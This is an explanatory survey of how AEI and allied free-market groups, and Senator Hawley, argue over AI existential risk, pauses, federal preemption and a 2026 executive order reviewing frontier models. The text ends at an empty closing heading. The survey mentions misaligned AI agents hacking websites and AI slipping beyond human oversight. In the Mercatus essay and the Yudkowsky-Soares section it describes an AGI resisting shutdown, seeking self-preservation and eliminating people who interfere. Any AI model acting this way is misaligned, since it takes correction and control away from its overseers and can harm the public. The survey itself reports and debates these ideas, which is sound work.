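# The American Enterprise Institute in the Right-of-Center Debate over AI Safety

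## What AEI scholars argue about AI risk

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a center-right think tank in Washington, D.C. It dates from 1938, and its original purpose, according to HeinOnline's *American Enterprise Institute*, was to teach the public the advantages of free, competitive enterprise. Its scholars now also write on foreign policy, defense, education and social questions. A 2018 mission statement, reproduced in *American Enterprise Institute* by the critical watchdog Militarist Monitor, commits the institute to limited government, private enterprise and "vigilant defense". That outlook now competes with the views of populist conservatives, who see large technology companies as a threat to workers, families and self-government and would use the state against them. In February 2023 Julius Krein, editor of *American Affairs*, alleged that AEI had recently held an all-staff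 meeting to discuss whether it was still a conservative institution. AEI's spokesperson, Keller (2023), called the allegation "laughably false".

Keller's reply also said that AEI takes no positions as an institution, backs no party or politician, and leaves its scholars free to disagree with management and with one another. Devex's *American Enterprise Institute (AEI)*, the institute's description of itself in a directory of development organizations, repeats this rule. DeSmog's *American Enterprise Institute (AEI)*, a profile by another watchdog, quotes AEI's statement that individual scholars "frequently do take positions on policy", including open advocacy for or against legislation.

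"AEI's line on AI" can therefore only mean a pattern in the views of named authors. The AEI writers best known for their work on AI want fast development and reject predictions that the technology will destroy humanity. An institute that declares a belief in free enterprise tends to attract people who think this way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had started from different views. Some of their colleagues, mostly in foreign policy, approach the subject differently.

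Their opponents are AI safety advocates, the researchers and campaigners who want precautions against catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Those precautions range from published safety plans to a halt in development. The two camps disagree most sharply about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

### The cost of delay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI work. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) replied within about a week. The R Street Institute's version of the same essay names its authors as Brent Orrell, a senior fellow at AEI; Adam Thierer, a senior research fellow at R Street, a free-market think tank; and Chris Meserole, who directed the AI initiative at the Brookings Institution.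 The three had just served together on a U.S. Chamber of Commerce commission on AI. Brookings is well to AEI's left, so the essay shows that opposition to the pause extended beyond AEI and beyond the political right.

Their case started with medicine. At the Cleveland Clinic, researchers told the commission about AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and about work on treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. The three wrote that a pause might delay such advances or prevent them altogether. They turned next to energy, and called its cost arguably the most important constraint on human flourishing. AI was already making fission reactors more efficient, and they expected it to be integral to running fusion reactors safely.

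The scholars also argue on strategic grounds that a country that halts AI development alone may lose its advantages over authoritarian competitors such as China, and with them some of its ability to handle new threats. As a precedent, they cite the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and pressed ahead with its own program. In their view, well-meaning countries will need advanced AI to stop people who would misuse it.

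The essay does not estimate how many lives or how much output would be lost in a six-month pause. It also describes the letter as a call to freeze AI deployment and research, but the letter asked only for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Hospitals could have kept using and improving tools that detect strokes. Much of the medical and energy evidence therefore concerns work that the letter would not have stopped, though a longer or broader halt could have affected it. This objection applies less to the point about China, which concerns the most advanced systems, and the letter did cover those.

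Another AEI blog post that July, *Do We Need a Reboot?* (2023), cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that fully deployed AI could add between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy, with almost all of the long-term benefit depending on early adoption. The post contends that "AI doomers", a critics' label for people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction, have a negativity bias that hides this cost from them. But McKinsey was comparing early and late use of AI across the economy. A pause in training new models would not stop businesses from adopting existing ones, so the estimate shows what is at stake in adoption but is little help in estimating what the 2023 proposal would have cost. The post accepts that AI needs scrutiny and regulation, but calls for a full accounting of risks and rewards first.

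### Existing law in place of precaution

Orrell, Thierer and Meserole argued that protections other than a pause were available. They wrote that civil rights law, consumer protection law, agencies' power to recall defective products and industry-specific rules already governed algorithms, and that courts and regulators could develop new tools "as actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". They also pointed to two recent federal documents, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither document binds developers, so most of the protection they described would have to come from the older laws.

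Bronwyn Howell, a nonresident senior fellow at AEI who teaches at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, has worked out the reasoning behind this preference more fully. She criticizes the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be restricted until it is shown to be safe. In the podcast interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), she says that under this principle, society allows a technology only if someone can guarantee that it will do no harm, or if it is released after testing, under prescribed conditions, with any harm held below a set level. The principle therefore doesn't always require a ban, since a release with guardrails can also satisfy it.

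Howell grants that this works fairly well for medicines. The people at risk are the ones who take the drug, earlier research gives some idea of what dose is dangerous, and trials narrow it down. Contracts also tie the maker to the people who handle the product. She thinks AI lacks most of these features. Models have emergent capabilities, meaning abilities their developers did not plan or foresee. Many contain other people's open-source software, and other developers build on them in ways the original maker cannot control. A regulator who does not know what the harms are may block something useful or guard against something that was never dangerous. The public may also believe that the new law has made it safe.

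Her historical example is the law that required a man with a flag to walk in front of early motor cars. She argues that lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although an engine was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the man and paid less attention to the car, so they were not ready for how fast cars could go when he was gone. She sees the same habit in the European Union's AI Act, which she says is directed at harms familiar from earlier technology, such as bias and deepfakes.

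Howell would instead wait and keep remedies ready. She teaches decision-making under uncertainty, and she told Pethokoukis that the standard advice in most situations is to gather more information before acting. In her view, liability law can deal with disasters after they happen, developers have their own reasons to test what they release, and academics have built many tools for measuring how models behave. She also objects to putting all of the risk on developers. Everyone stands to gain from AI, she argues, so society should perhaps carry a share of the risk, and heavy compliance costs would leave the field to the few companies that can afford them. She suggests that regulators might learn more from Elinor Ostrom, the economist who studied how communities manage shared resources, than from product safety rules.

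Pethokoukis raised a counterargument he had heard from others. If governments wait and something goes badly wrong, the backlash could be much harsher than modest rules adopted early, so an early consensus on guardrails might favor innovation. Howell answered that this assumes people know what to regulate against, and in many cases they do not. Her answer is consistent with the rest of her view, but it does not fully address the argument, because a disaster would cause a backlash even if no one could have foreseen it.

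Her main evidence is also weaker than she suggests. She cited Stanford researchers' count of 123 incidents in which AI caused harm in 2023, a tiny number compared with the daily use of ChatGPT alone. Such a count includes only harms that someone noticed and reported. It also reflects the models of 2023, and Howell herself criticizes regulators for judging a new technology by the record of an old one.

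The larger gap in the case for waiting is existential risk. Laws that apply only after harm occurs suit injuries that a court can compensate, and human extinction is not one of them. To cover existential risk, the case needs the further premise that the worst outcome is too unlikely to plan for.

### Whether AI would have a motive

Jim Harper, whose recent work at AEI is mostly about privacy and surveillance, offered such a premise in November 2026. In *The Essential Reason AI Will Not Kill Us*, Harper (2026) holds that an AI "loosed on the world" would have no reason or impulse to harm people. He is confident on this point, whereas Howell argues from how little anyone knows about what AI will do.

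The idea has a precedent in the argument over the 2023 pause. *No to the AI Pause*, from Pethokoukis's newsletter *Faster, Please!*, addresses the worry that language models have already gained abilities nobody predicted, such as arithmetic, and that later models might gain dangerous ones their makers cannot control. It replies that AI is "neither alive nor magic", and that steady progress in computing is a long way from computers becoming self-aware. Howell accepts the unpredictability that the article plays down, and sees it as a reason to hold off on rules.

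"Reason" and "impulse" need separate treatment. It is easy to grant that software has no inborn aggression, but harder to settle whether it could have a reason to do harm, because people could obstruct a system's goal. AI safety advocates usually have this second possibility in mind, and it does not require hostility. Harper's premise also does not cover people who turn AI on others. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, shares Harper's doubts about extinction but still fears that some humans will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others.

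### Up Wing and Down Wing

James Pethokoukis writes on economics at AEI and publishes *Faster, Please!*, a newsletter he addresses to "pro-growth/progress/abundance Up Wingers". He uses "Up Wing" for people who welcome growth and technological change, and "Down Wing" for those who resist them. He focuses on the people who are afraid of AI, whereas Howell focuses on rules and Harper on machines.

Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, separates opponents of data centers into two groups. Ordinary Americans object that a data center outside town uses too much electricity, land or water. They may also have vague worries about jobs or about machines getting out of control, but he thinks these count for less. He calls the second group, professional activists, "Down Wing through and through". In his view, they use data centers as a convenient way to attack AI, which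 stands for what they really oppose, human freedom in the pursuit of material progress.

He supports this with a parallel to climate politics. He argues that the same interests that presented climate change as the ultimate challenge, and demanded social upheaval to prevent extinction, now present AI as the final threat to the species. Pethokoukis calls carbon pollution a real problem, but he objects to the habit of turning each problem into a case for stopping growth. According to the essay's subtitle, an "AI safety establishment" is already printing the permission slips for the new frontier. In October 2026 he made a related comparison with space exploration in *Whether Space or AI, the Perils of Playing It Safe* (Pethokoukis 2026), a post that opens with the astronomer Carl Sagan's image of Earth as the shore of a cosmic ocean.

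This may well explain why some campaigners join the fight over data centers. It does not help judge whether the danger is real, since people with bad motives can be right about a risk. It is also a rather poor fit for some of the people raising the alarm, as became clear the following month.

### Disagreement within AEI

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Franzen recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, adds that Sam Altman of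 OpenAI and Elon Musk also backed pacing, after a series of incidents involving misaligned AI agents. Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, defines pacing as deliberately running frontier AI research below its top speed, for example by capping the computing power that companies spend on it, while they continue to deploy AI. Hostility to technological progress is unlikely to explain the alarm of people who have spent years and a great deal of money building the technology.

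AEI's writers responded in different ways. On September 25, Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, took a position close to her view of two years earlier, telling AI leaders to look within for solutions and stop passing the regulatory problem to politicians. By December she was stressing the industries that use AI. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, contends that managing risk in every industry that applies AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. She adds that developers cannot do all of this alone and should not be expected to. The two posts are consistent if AI companies are to decide how fast they build, while banks, hospitals and other users are responsible for how they use the models. She does now count frontier models among the risks that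 someone has to manage.

Pethokoukis treats advanced AI as a real prospect. In *The End of Work?* (Faster, Please!, February 2026), he named two developments that would make AI the central issue of the 2028 presidential election: the automation of most office tasks within 18 months, and a growing sense that self-improving systems were gaining real autonomy and slipping beyond human oversight. This political forecast does not commit him to a view on whether the systems would in fact escape control. He also takes seriously the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. His September 2026 piece on the subject is titled "Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad".

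The split is clearest over China. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, published on September 17, Marc Thiessen (2026), a *Washington Post* columnist and longtime AEI fellow, argues that the real threat to humanity is that Americans will panic, slow down and lose the race. During the Cold War, he argues, the United States could have caught up with a Soviet lead in missiles by building more of them. AI is different because better AI builds better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. He takes this point from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, a defense company that sells autonomous systems and so has a commercial interest in the race. Supporters of pacing worry about the same mechanism. Parrack describes their fear as a loop in which AI systems help to build more capable successors until progress outruns anyone's ability to keep control. If Thiessen is right about the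 loop, it is a reason to want the lead, but also a reason to doubt that the leader could control what it had built.

Hal Brands had published nearly the opposite conclusion the day before in an AEI column, *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*. Brands is a senior fellow at AEI who studies foreign policy and defense strategy, and he also holds a chair at Johns Hopkins University. He writes that if the United States is thinking about pausing or pacing AI, it must also get serious about securing the same restraint from China.

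Brands is hawkish on the AI race with China. A year earlier, in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, Brands (2025) complained that President Trump was gutting policies that might hold Beijing back. In August 2025 he also noted, in *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*, that even Chinese companies admit American export controls have slowed them down. A country that can limit its rival's supply of advanced chips has more room to slow its own research. Parrack reaches a similar conclusion. He calculates that the American advantage lies in having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, a lead of several years, while the lead in research is only a few months. Another AEI fellow, Ryan Fedasiuk, who works on US-China relations, technology and national power (CEPA, *Ryan Fedasiuk*), also concentrates on computing power. He discussed the race in those terms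 on Pethokoukis's podcast in August 2026, according to a summary in Faster, Please! An emphasis on chips does not by itself favor slowing down, but it makes a few months of research look less decisive than they do in Thiessen's column.

Of these writers, Brands comes closest to the supporters of a slowdown. His condition is strategic and does not commit him to Hubinger's estimate of the danger or any other. It still changes the argument that Orrell, Thierer and Meserole began in 2023. Their objection about China was to a unilateral halt, so it would not apply if China halted too. They could still object that a halt would hold back progress in medicine and energy, but they would have to show how much a slowdown confined to frontier research would do so.

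## How four allied groups compare with AEI

AEI's critics of a pause have allies at four other organizations that favor free markets and fast development. They are the R Street Institute, where Thierer works; the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University; the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies; and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that works on technology policy. Writers at all four oppose halting AI, but they disagree about how dangerous it could become and what the federal government should do about it. Those disagreements began to matter in practice in June 2026, when the Trump administration began to control the release of new models.

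### One set of rules for the country

Thierer's best argument is about who should make the rules. Thierer (2025), testifying before a House subcommittee that September, asked Congress for a single national framework that would preempt, or override, state rules on AI development. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws had failed in Congress that summer. More than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Thierer argued that developers serve a national market and must comply with the most aggressive state's rules, so one or two large legislatures end up setting policy for everyone. He quoted three Democratic governors, including Kathy Hochul of New York, who had similar worries about a patchwork of laws.

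Under his plan, federal law would cover how companies build models, and states would keep policing harmful uses inside their borders under general laws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would oversee the safety of frontier models. He said state officials lack the technical expertise and the classified intelligence that could bear on AI safety. The plan is more active than the one he signed with Orrell in 2023, which relied mainly on older laws. It also fits poorly with Howell's doubt that regulators know what to guard against.

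The count of pending bills exaggerates the burden, because most bills never become law. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball of FAI names California, New York and Illinois as the three states that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. He would turn those laws into a federal one. Thierer's point about a national market holds even for three states. The bigger weakness in Thierer's plan is that companies are free to ignore the standards NIST writes. Thierer said Congress could give NIST and CAISI more authority. If Congress preempted the states and did nothing else, developers would face no binding safety rules written for frontier models.

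Thierer also argues that lawmakers turn to restrictions because of "technopanics," waves of public alarm about a new technology that run ahead of the evidence and encourage hasty rules. He and the Abundance Institute applied the idea to AI in a 2024 paper, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. Its sources include news stories about the ethics of AI-generated art in 2022, New York City's decision to block ChatGPT in its schools in January 2023, and a *New York Times* columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot the next month. None of those episodes was about extinction. Like Pethokoukis's talk of Down Wingers, the theory is about the people who are afraid, but whether their fear is justified depends on what AI can do.

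### Chilson's case against the extinction argument

Neil Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and was once chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Reason's *Neil Chilson*. His *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason* in 2026, reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

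Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. They expect computers to surpass people at both, because computers are faster, can copy themselves and can modify their own design. Engineers train AI systems rather than program them line by line, so nobody can fully specify the systems' goals. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, would have goals slightly different from ours, pursue them without limit and eliminate people who interfered.

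Chilson first objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence, which includes steering the world as well as predicting it. He argues that this definition implies that every sufficiently intelligent system will try to shape the world, so Yudkowsky and Soares never have to show that any real system would. In his examples, an economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a commute but cannot clear the traffic. He says steering also requires feedback, memory, lasting goals and some means of acting, while language models only predict. Companies build agents out of these models, but he says the parts that set goals, plan and act are traditional software that engineers can interpret.

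Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online material that predicting well sometimes requires steering, because a system may have to run experiments. Chilson answers that a weather model that could run experiments would forecast better but still would not control the weather.

He then uses complex systems to argue that incomplete understanding does not mean loss of control. Markets predict scarcity, steer resources and have brought great prosperity, though nobody designed or fully understands them. Farmers grew food for millennia without knowing any biochemistry. A superintelligence that had to experiment in the real world would also encounter markets, societies and ecosystems that respond to its actions. Some of these systems allow no computational shortcut to an accurate forecast, so an AI trying to steer civilization would face the same uncertainty as human planners.

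The account of agents is the weakest step in the argument. In current agents, the trained model usually chooses what to do next, and the conventional software around it mostly carries out its commands. *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes concern over models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos that can autonomously find and exploit hidden flaws in real-world software. Developers are adding the ability to steer whether or not intelligence implies it, so the dispute over how to define intelligence settles little. The argument from complexity counts more against the book's certainty that everyone would die than against a serious chance of catastrophe, because an AI could do enormous damage without forecasting the whole economy. The comparison with markets is reassuring partly because markets run on what people want to buy,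 and an AI that did not need human customers would lack that restraint.

Chilson objects just as strongly to the book's remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban private possession of more than eight advanced AI chips without oversight, make AI research a crime and have an international coalition destroy rogue data centers, by airstrike if necessary. Chilson calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and wants governance to focus on cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption. He relies more on limits to what any AI could control, while AEI's Harper bases his confidence on AI having no reason to hurt anyone.

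The Abundance Institute is separate from the abundance movement, a loose coalition, much of it center-left, that wants to make housing, energy and infrastructure easier to build. On September 21, 2026, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote that calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence were inevitable because people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption of market capitalism. He courts supporters of abundance in his own newsletter, so he was criticizing people he would normally count as allies. Chilson's review puts him on Pethokoukis's side in opposing a ban. Two weeks after that article, in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (2026), Pethokoukis wrote that AI doomers had borrowed their script from Frank Herbert's *Dune*, and he recommended Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* as a story of patience through crisis.

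### Dependence as the likelier danger

The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About*, an essay from about 2023, starts from premises much closer to Yudkowsky's. It grants that an AGI would reason its way to self-preservation, resist shutdown, and acquire electricity and information to secure its future. But it argues that such an AGI would realize it needed people, because without them server bills would go unpaid and squirrels would eat through the fiber-optic cables. Trying to exterminate people would also provoke sabotage and generations of guerrilla war, so the AGI would do better to find human partners and reward them.

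The essay therefore predicts "domestication", much as humans turned wolves into loyal companions. People would come to depend on AI as they now depend on urban freeways, which are hard to remove even where they wrecked neighborhoods. Most would live comfortably, but felons, dissidents and disruptive drunks, along with their families, would end up on growing no-fly, no-ride and no-bank lists.

The point about survival holds only while machines need human maintenance, and the same essay looks forward to robots that cook and work in warehouses. Domestication is also not clearly separate from existential risk, because people who had become an AGI's "vassals and subjects" might well have permanently lost control of their future.

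The essay still opposes a pause, arguing that it would stop only commercial and consumer AI while armies and intelligence agencies carried on. As a comparison, it notes that American forces have used drones weighing over three tons for 20 years, while in 2023 Walmart needed two licensed operators for each drone delivery. This is a good argument against a pause that exempts governments, but it does not apply to one that also binds them.

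Scholars at Mercatus have held more than one view of AI. Ball was a research fellow in its Artificial Intelligence & Progress Project, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Dean Woodley Ball*. He has been more skeptical of existential risk than the essay, but has favored a larger role for government.

### Ball and Hammond at FAI

Ball has changed employers often, so his statements need dates. Before entering government, he also worked at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was a policy fellow at Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI developers. He then spent five months in the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours. In August 2025, FAI announced his appointment in *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025). Awesome Capital's *OpenAI Taps Trump’s Former AI Adviser* (2026) reports that he also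 became a visiting fellow at the conservative Heritage Foundation in March 2026. FAI announced in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) that he would start at OpenAI on July 6 and remain a non-resident senior fellow at FAI.

Ball called AI doom "extremely unlikely" in Hyperdimensional in January 2024. Like Chilson, he drew on ideas about complex systems, in his case from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner can gather the knowledge an economy runs on because it is scattered among so many people. A program can master the board game Go, Ball argued, because the rules never change and the whole board is visible. Neither is true of real life, so superior intelligence does not guarantee victory there. An AI trying to take over would also need weapons and resources, and people would notice and could destroy its data centers. Ball added that language models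 could describe plans but could not develop feasible ones and carry them out.

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, while at FAI, Ball put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. According to a summary by the host, Wiblin, Ball doubted that such a system could instantly achieve any goal, and he worried more about the erosion of human control than about rogue AI.

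Shortly before the June 2026 order, Ball wrote that he was skeptical of existential risk and opposed pauses and bans. When Congressman Don Beyer asked why, he replied in Hyperdimensional that researchers had made more progress than many expected on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also expected companies to insist on keeping their data from competitors, which would limit what any one AI could know, and he thought the practical returns to intelligence were very high but not infinite.

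He made an exception for biology, where he found it plausible that AI could design a weapon capable of wiping out humanity. This is a large exception, because one route to extinction is enough. He proposes stronger biosecurity, and in late June he wrote that the administration still had an immense amount of work to do on it. His view of what AI can do had also changed. He told Beyer that the main obstacle to using AI agents in his own work was access to data, not the models' ability. He no longer made his 2024 point about planning, so his argument depended more on the point about scattered knowledge.

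Samuel Hammond, Ball's colleague at FAI, also opposes stopping AI. The Mercatus essay quotes him saying that the goal should be "to in some sense master it". He and Ball disagree about how far to trust the government to do that.

### The federal turn toward oversight

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to CFR, it asks AI companies to voluntarily give the government access to "covered frontier models" for a cybersecurity review, up to 30 days before they release the models to "other trusted partners". A leaked draft had allowed up to 90 days. The National Security Agency leads the classified benchmarking that determines which models are covered. The order states that it is not intended to create a licensing system.

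On June 12 the Commerce Department barred people who were not US nationals, including foreign employees of American companies, from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later. The government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the directive on June 30. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported in October that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models. The paper's full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

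*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects early reactions to the order. Ball called it a "small-medium sized" mistake that laid the groundwork for licensing. He pointed out that if the threshold for review was classified, researchers would not know whether the order covered the model they were training. He also asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. Yet a Lawfare analysis that Kevin Frazier co-wrote found the vetting section "conspicuously hands-off" and similar to a "kick the tires" period that he and Ball had proposed. Ball seems to have objected more to the secrecy and to what might follow than to early access itself.

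Hammond was glad that the order existed and worried less than Ball about licensing. He shared the concern about secrecy and wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to do the core work, with the NSA in a supporting role. He warned that foreign customers might lose trust in American models that had passed through a spy agency.

Chilson welcomed the disclaimer and the shorter window. He objected that the order set no firm deadline for the government to decide whether a model was covered, or to give input on which partners could receive the model after the 30 days. Officials could use those gaps to favor some companies over others. But the order replaced an informal practice that was already open to arbitrary use, so he thought it might be an improvement if Congress watched it closely.

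The action against Anthropic made the objections more pressing. A day after the directive, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) presented it as further evidence that the United States needs more stable AI regulation. Two weeks later, Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary program had become the licensing regime he had predicted. By then OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, and nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. Ball explained that each week of delay is expensive because developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months on the market. He added that safeguards improve only through large-scale use, and that restricting frontier AI to a few powerful institutions is itself dangerous.

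In the same essay, Ball accepts that the administration was right to act on catastrophic risk. He blames officials and outside allies who had spent the previous year "singing a lullaby" about frontier AI and had treated modest state transparency laws as the greater threat. He recalls that people in AI policy had wanted to alert the government early so that it would not overreact later. This is close to the argument Pethokoukis put to Howell in 2024, that modest early rules might prevent a harsher backlash. The events of June 2026 are some evidence for that argument, although the government was responding to new capabilities and no disaster had occurred.

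Ball instead proposes that the government license private auditors, who would check whether developers follow their own safety plans and how they manage AI that helps build its successors. Congress could require certification, or reward it with legal protection or access to government contracts. He prefers to regulate companies rather than individual models because models change quickly and developers use powerful ones internally before releasing them. In a *New York Times* op-ed that June, quoted in The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, he and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, asked Congress to mandate such audits.

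The Dossier attacks Ball's audit proposal as a way for leading AI companies to entrench themselves. Ball was about to join one of them, OpenAI, and the auditors would begin by applying standards the companies had written. He concedes the point about standards but replies that nobody else yet knows how to write better ones. He had been making the proposal for 18 months, well before the OpenAI job.

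Ball and Hammond have moved far from a simple preference for less government, as a libertarian objection from the Cato Institute (2026) shows. In July, Cato described a "supposedly" voluntary order and the White House's subsequent turn to export controls. It warned that the risk of official retaliation is especially high for a product people can use to create expressive content. Ball and Chilson share Cato's fear of arbitrary power, but Ball would respond with a new law and mandatory audits.

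For R Street, Mercatus and AEI, the best guide to their views on the order is what their writers had said earlier. Thierer had wanted NIST and CAISI to oversee frontier models, with any new powers coming from Congress, whereas the order gave classified benchmarking to the NSA. The Mercatus essay had listed government auditors inside AI companies among the proposals of a movement it criticized for misreading the risk. Howell's objection to rules written before anyone knows the harm would seem to apply to a pre-release review as well. Because these are inferences, the last column of the table is blank for Mercatus and AEI, which does not imply that they are neutral.

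| Group | Existential risk | Pauses | Preemption | Federal model testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEI | Harper: AI would have no reason to harm people | Orrell: against; Brands: any restraint must also bind China | | |
| R Street | | Thierer: against | Thierer: for, on frontier models | Thierer (2025): NIST and CAISI should oversee frontier safety |
| Abundance Institute | Chilson: rejects the case for inevitable extinction | Chilson: against a ban on research | | Chilson: the June order may help but needs scrutiny |
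| Mercatus Center | 2023 essay: dependence is likelier than extinction | 2023 essay: against | | |
| FAI | Ball: skeptical, except about biology | Ball and Hammond: against | Ball: for, on frontier models | Ball: prefers licensed private auditors; Hammond: for, under CAISI |

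## Josh Hawley and the populist right

Writers at AEI and its four allies argue mainly about how dangerous AI is and how far the federal government should go in response. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, asks who will own the technology and what will happen to people whose jobs it can do.

### Two speeches

On September 4, 2025, Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference in Washington that the ideology behind the race to build AI is transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind. He traced it to the eugenicist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley stressed the words "a few". In his view, people who want to overcome human limits come to despise ordinary people, especially farmers, builders and others who live by physical labor.

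His other argument, about liberty, does not depend on what technology executives believe about immortality. He said that 20 years of smartphones, social media and data collection had moved power "from us to them", and that AI would move more by making workers dispensable. He cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He also said self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", but gave no evidence that it would happen that fast.

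The argument about transhumanism is much the weaker of the two. That same month, a writer in The American Conservative objected that transhumanism is a fringe idea and that it is silly to treat it as conservatism's main enemy. Like Pethokoukis's talk of Down Wingers, the transhumanism argument is a claim about opponents' hidden beliefs and does not show that they are wrong.

Hawley wanted to reserve most jobs for humans, and to let only humans drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. Under his proposals, people would own certain kinds of data about themselves and could sue companies that used it. Companies would have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine, and the government would inspect all frontier AI systems.

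Senator Josh Hawley made his case on AI to fellow Republicans on June 2, 2026, at a gala held by American Compass, a populist think tank with close ties to Vice President JD Vance. President Trump had signed his order on reviewing new AI models hours earlier. In excerpts his office published as *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), Hawley told Republicans they could be "the party of the boardroom", serving donors and share prices, or the party of the worker, the family and the small town. He said that AI, left to itself, would concentrate power in fewer hands than ever before. The Dispatch reported that Hawley avoided criticizing Trump, but it read the speech as an implicit indictment of Vance's stance on AI and his ties to Silicon Valley investors.

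Hawley (2026) was more moderate a week later in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, which describes AI as a tool that can do good or ill and grants that automating some work may create opportunities elsewhere. He still rejects a universal basic income, because he thinks work gives people dignity as well as money. But on jobs he asks only that the government find out what is happening and help workers adapt, a much milder proposal than banning driverless trucks.

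### The bills

Hawley's Senate office lists six AI bills in its introduction to the op-ed. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports a seventh, which Hawley introduced with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat.

| Bill | What it would do | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Punish companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them toward self-harm | Passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 22–0 in April 2026; awaiting a floor vote in June |
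| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control | Sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| Liability bill with Murphy | Make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment when AI agents hack | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
| GRID Act | Make data centers supply their own power and disclose their utility use | Introduced in February 2026 |
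| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make employers report layoffs caused by AI | Introduced |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Let people sue companies that train AI on their data without consent | Introduced |
| AI LEAD Act | Open AI developers to product liability suits | Introduced |

His partners on these bills are often Democrats, and most of the resistance comes from Republicans. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, another Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on the risk evaluation bill in September after swarms of AI agents hacked public websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before the election. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

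Hawley's bill with Murphy is closer to AEI's thinking than his speeches suggest. Howell wants liability law to deal with disasters after they happen, and the bill works that way. It also divides responsibility between developers and users, which partly answers her complaint about putting all the risk on developers. At a hearing Hawley chaired on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm supported parts of both sides' arguments. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm said that consumer protection law and state tort law could already apply to AI companies, as Orrell and Thierer had argued in 2023. But he added that hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard written for human criminals. He favored strict liability for developers, under which they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

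### Where populists and safety advocates agree

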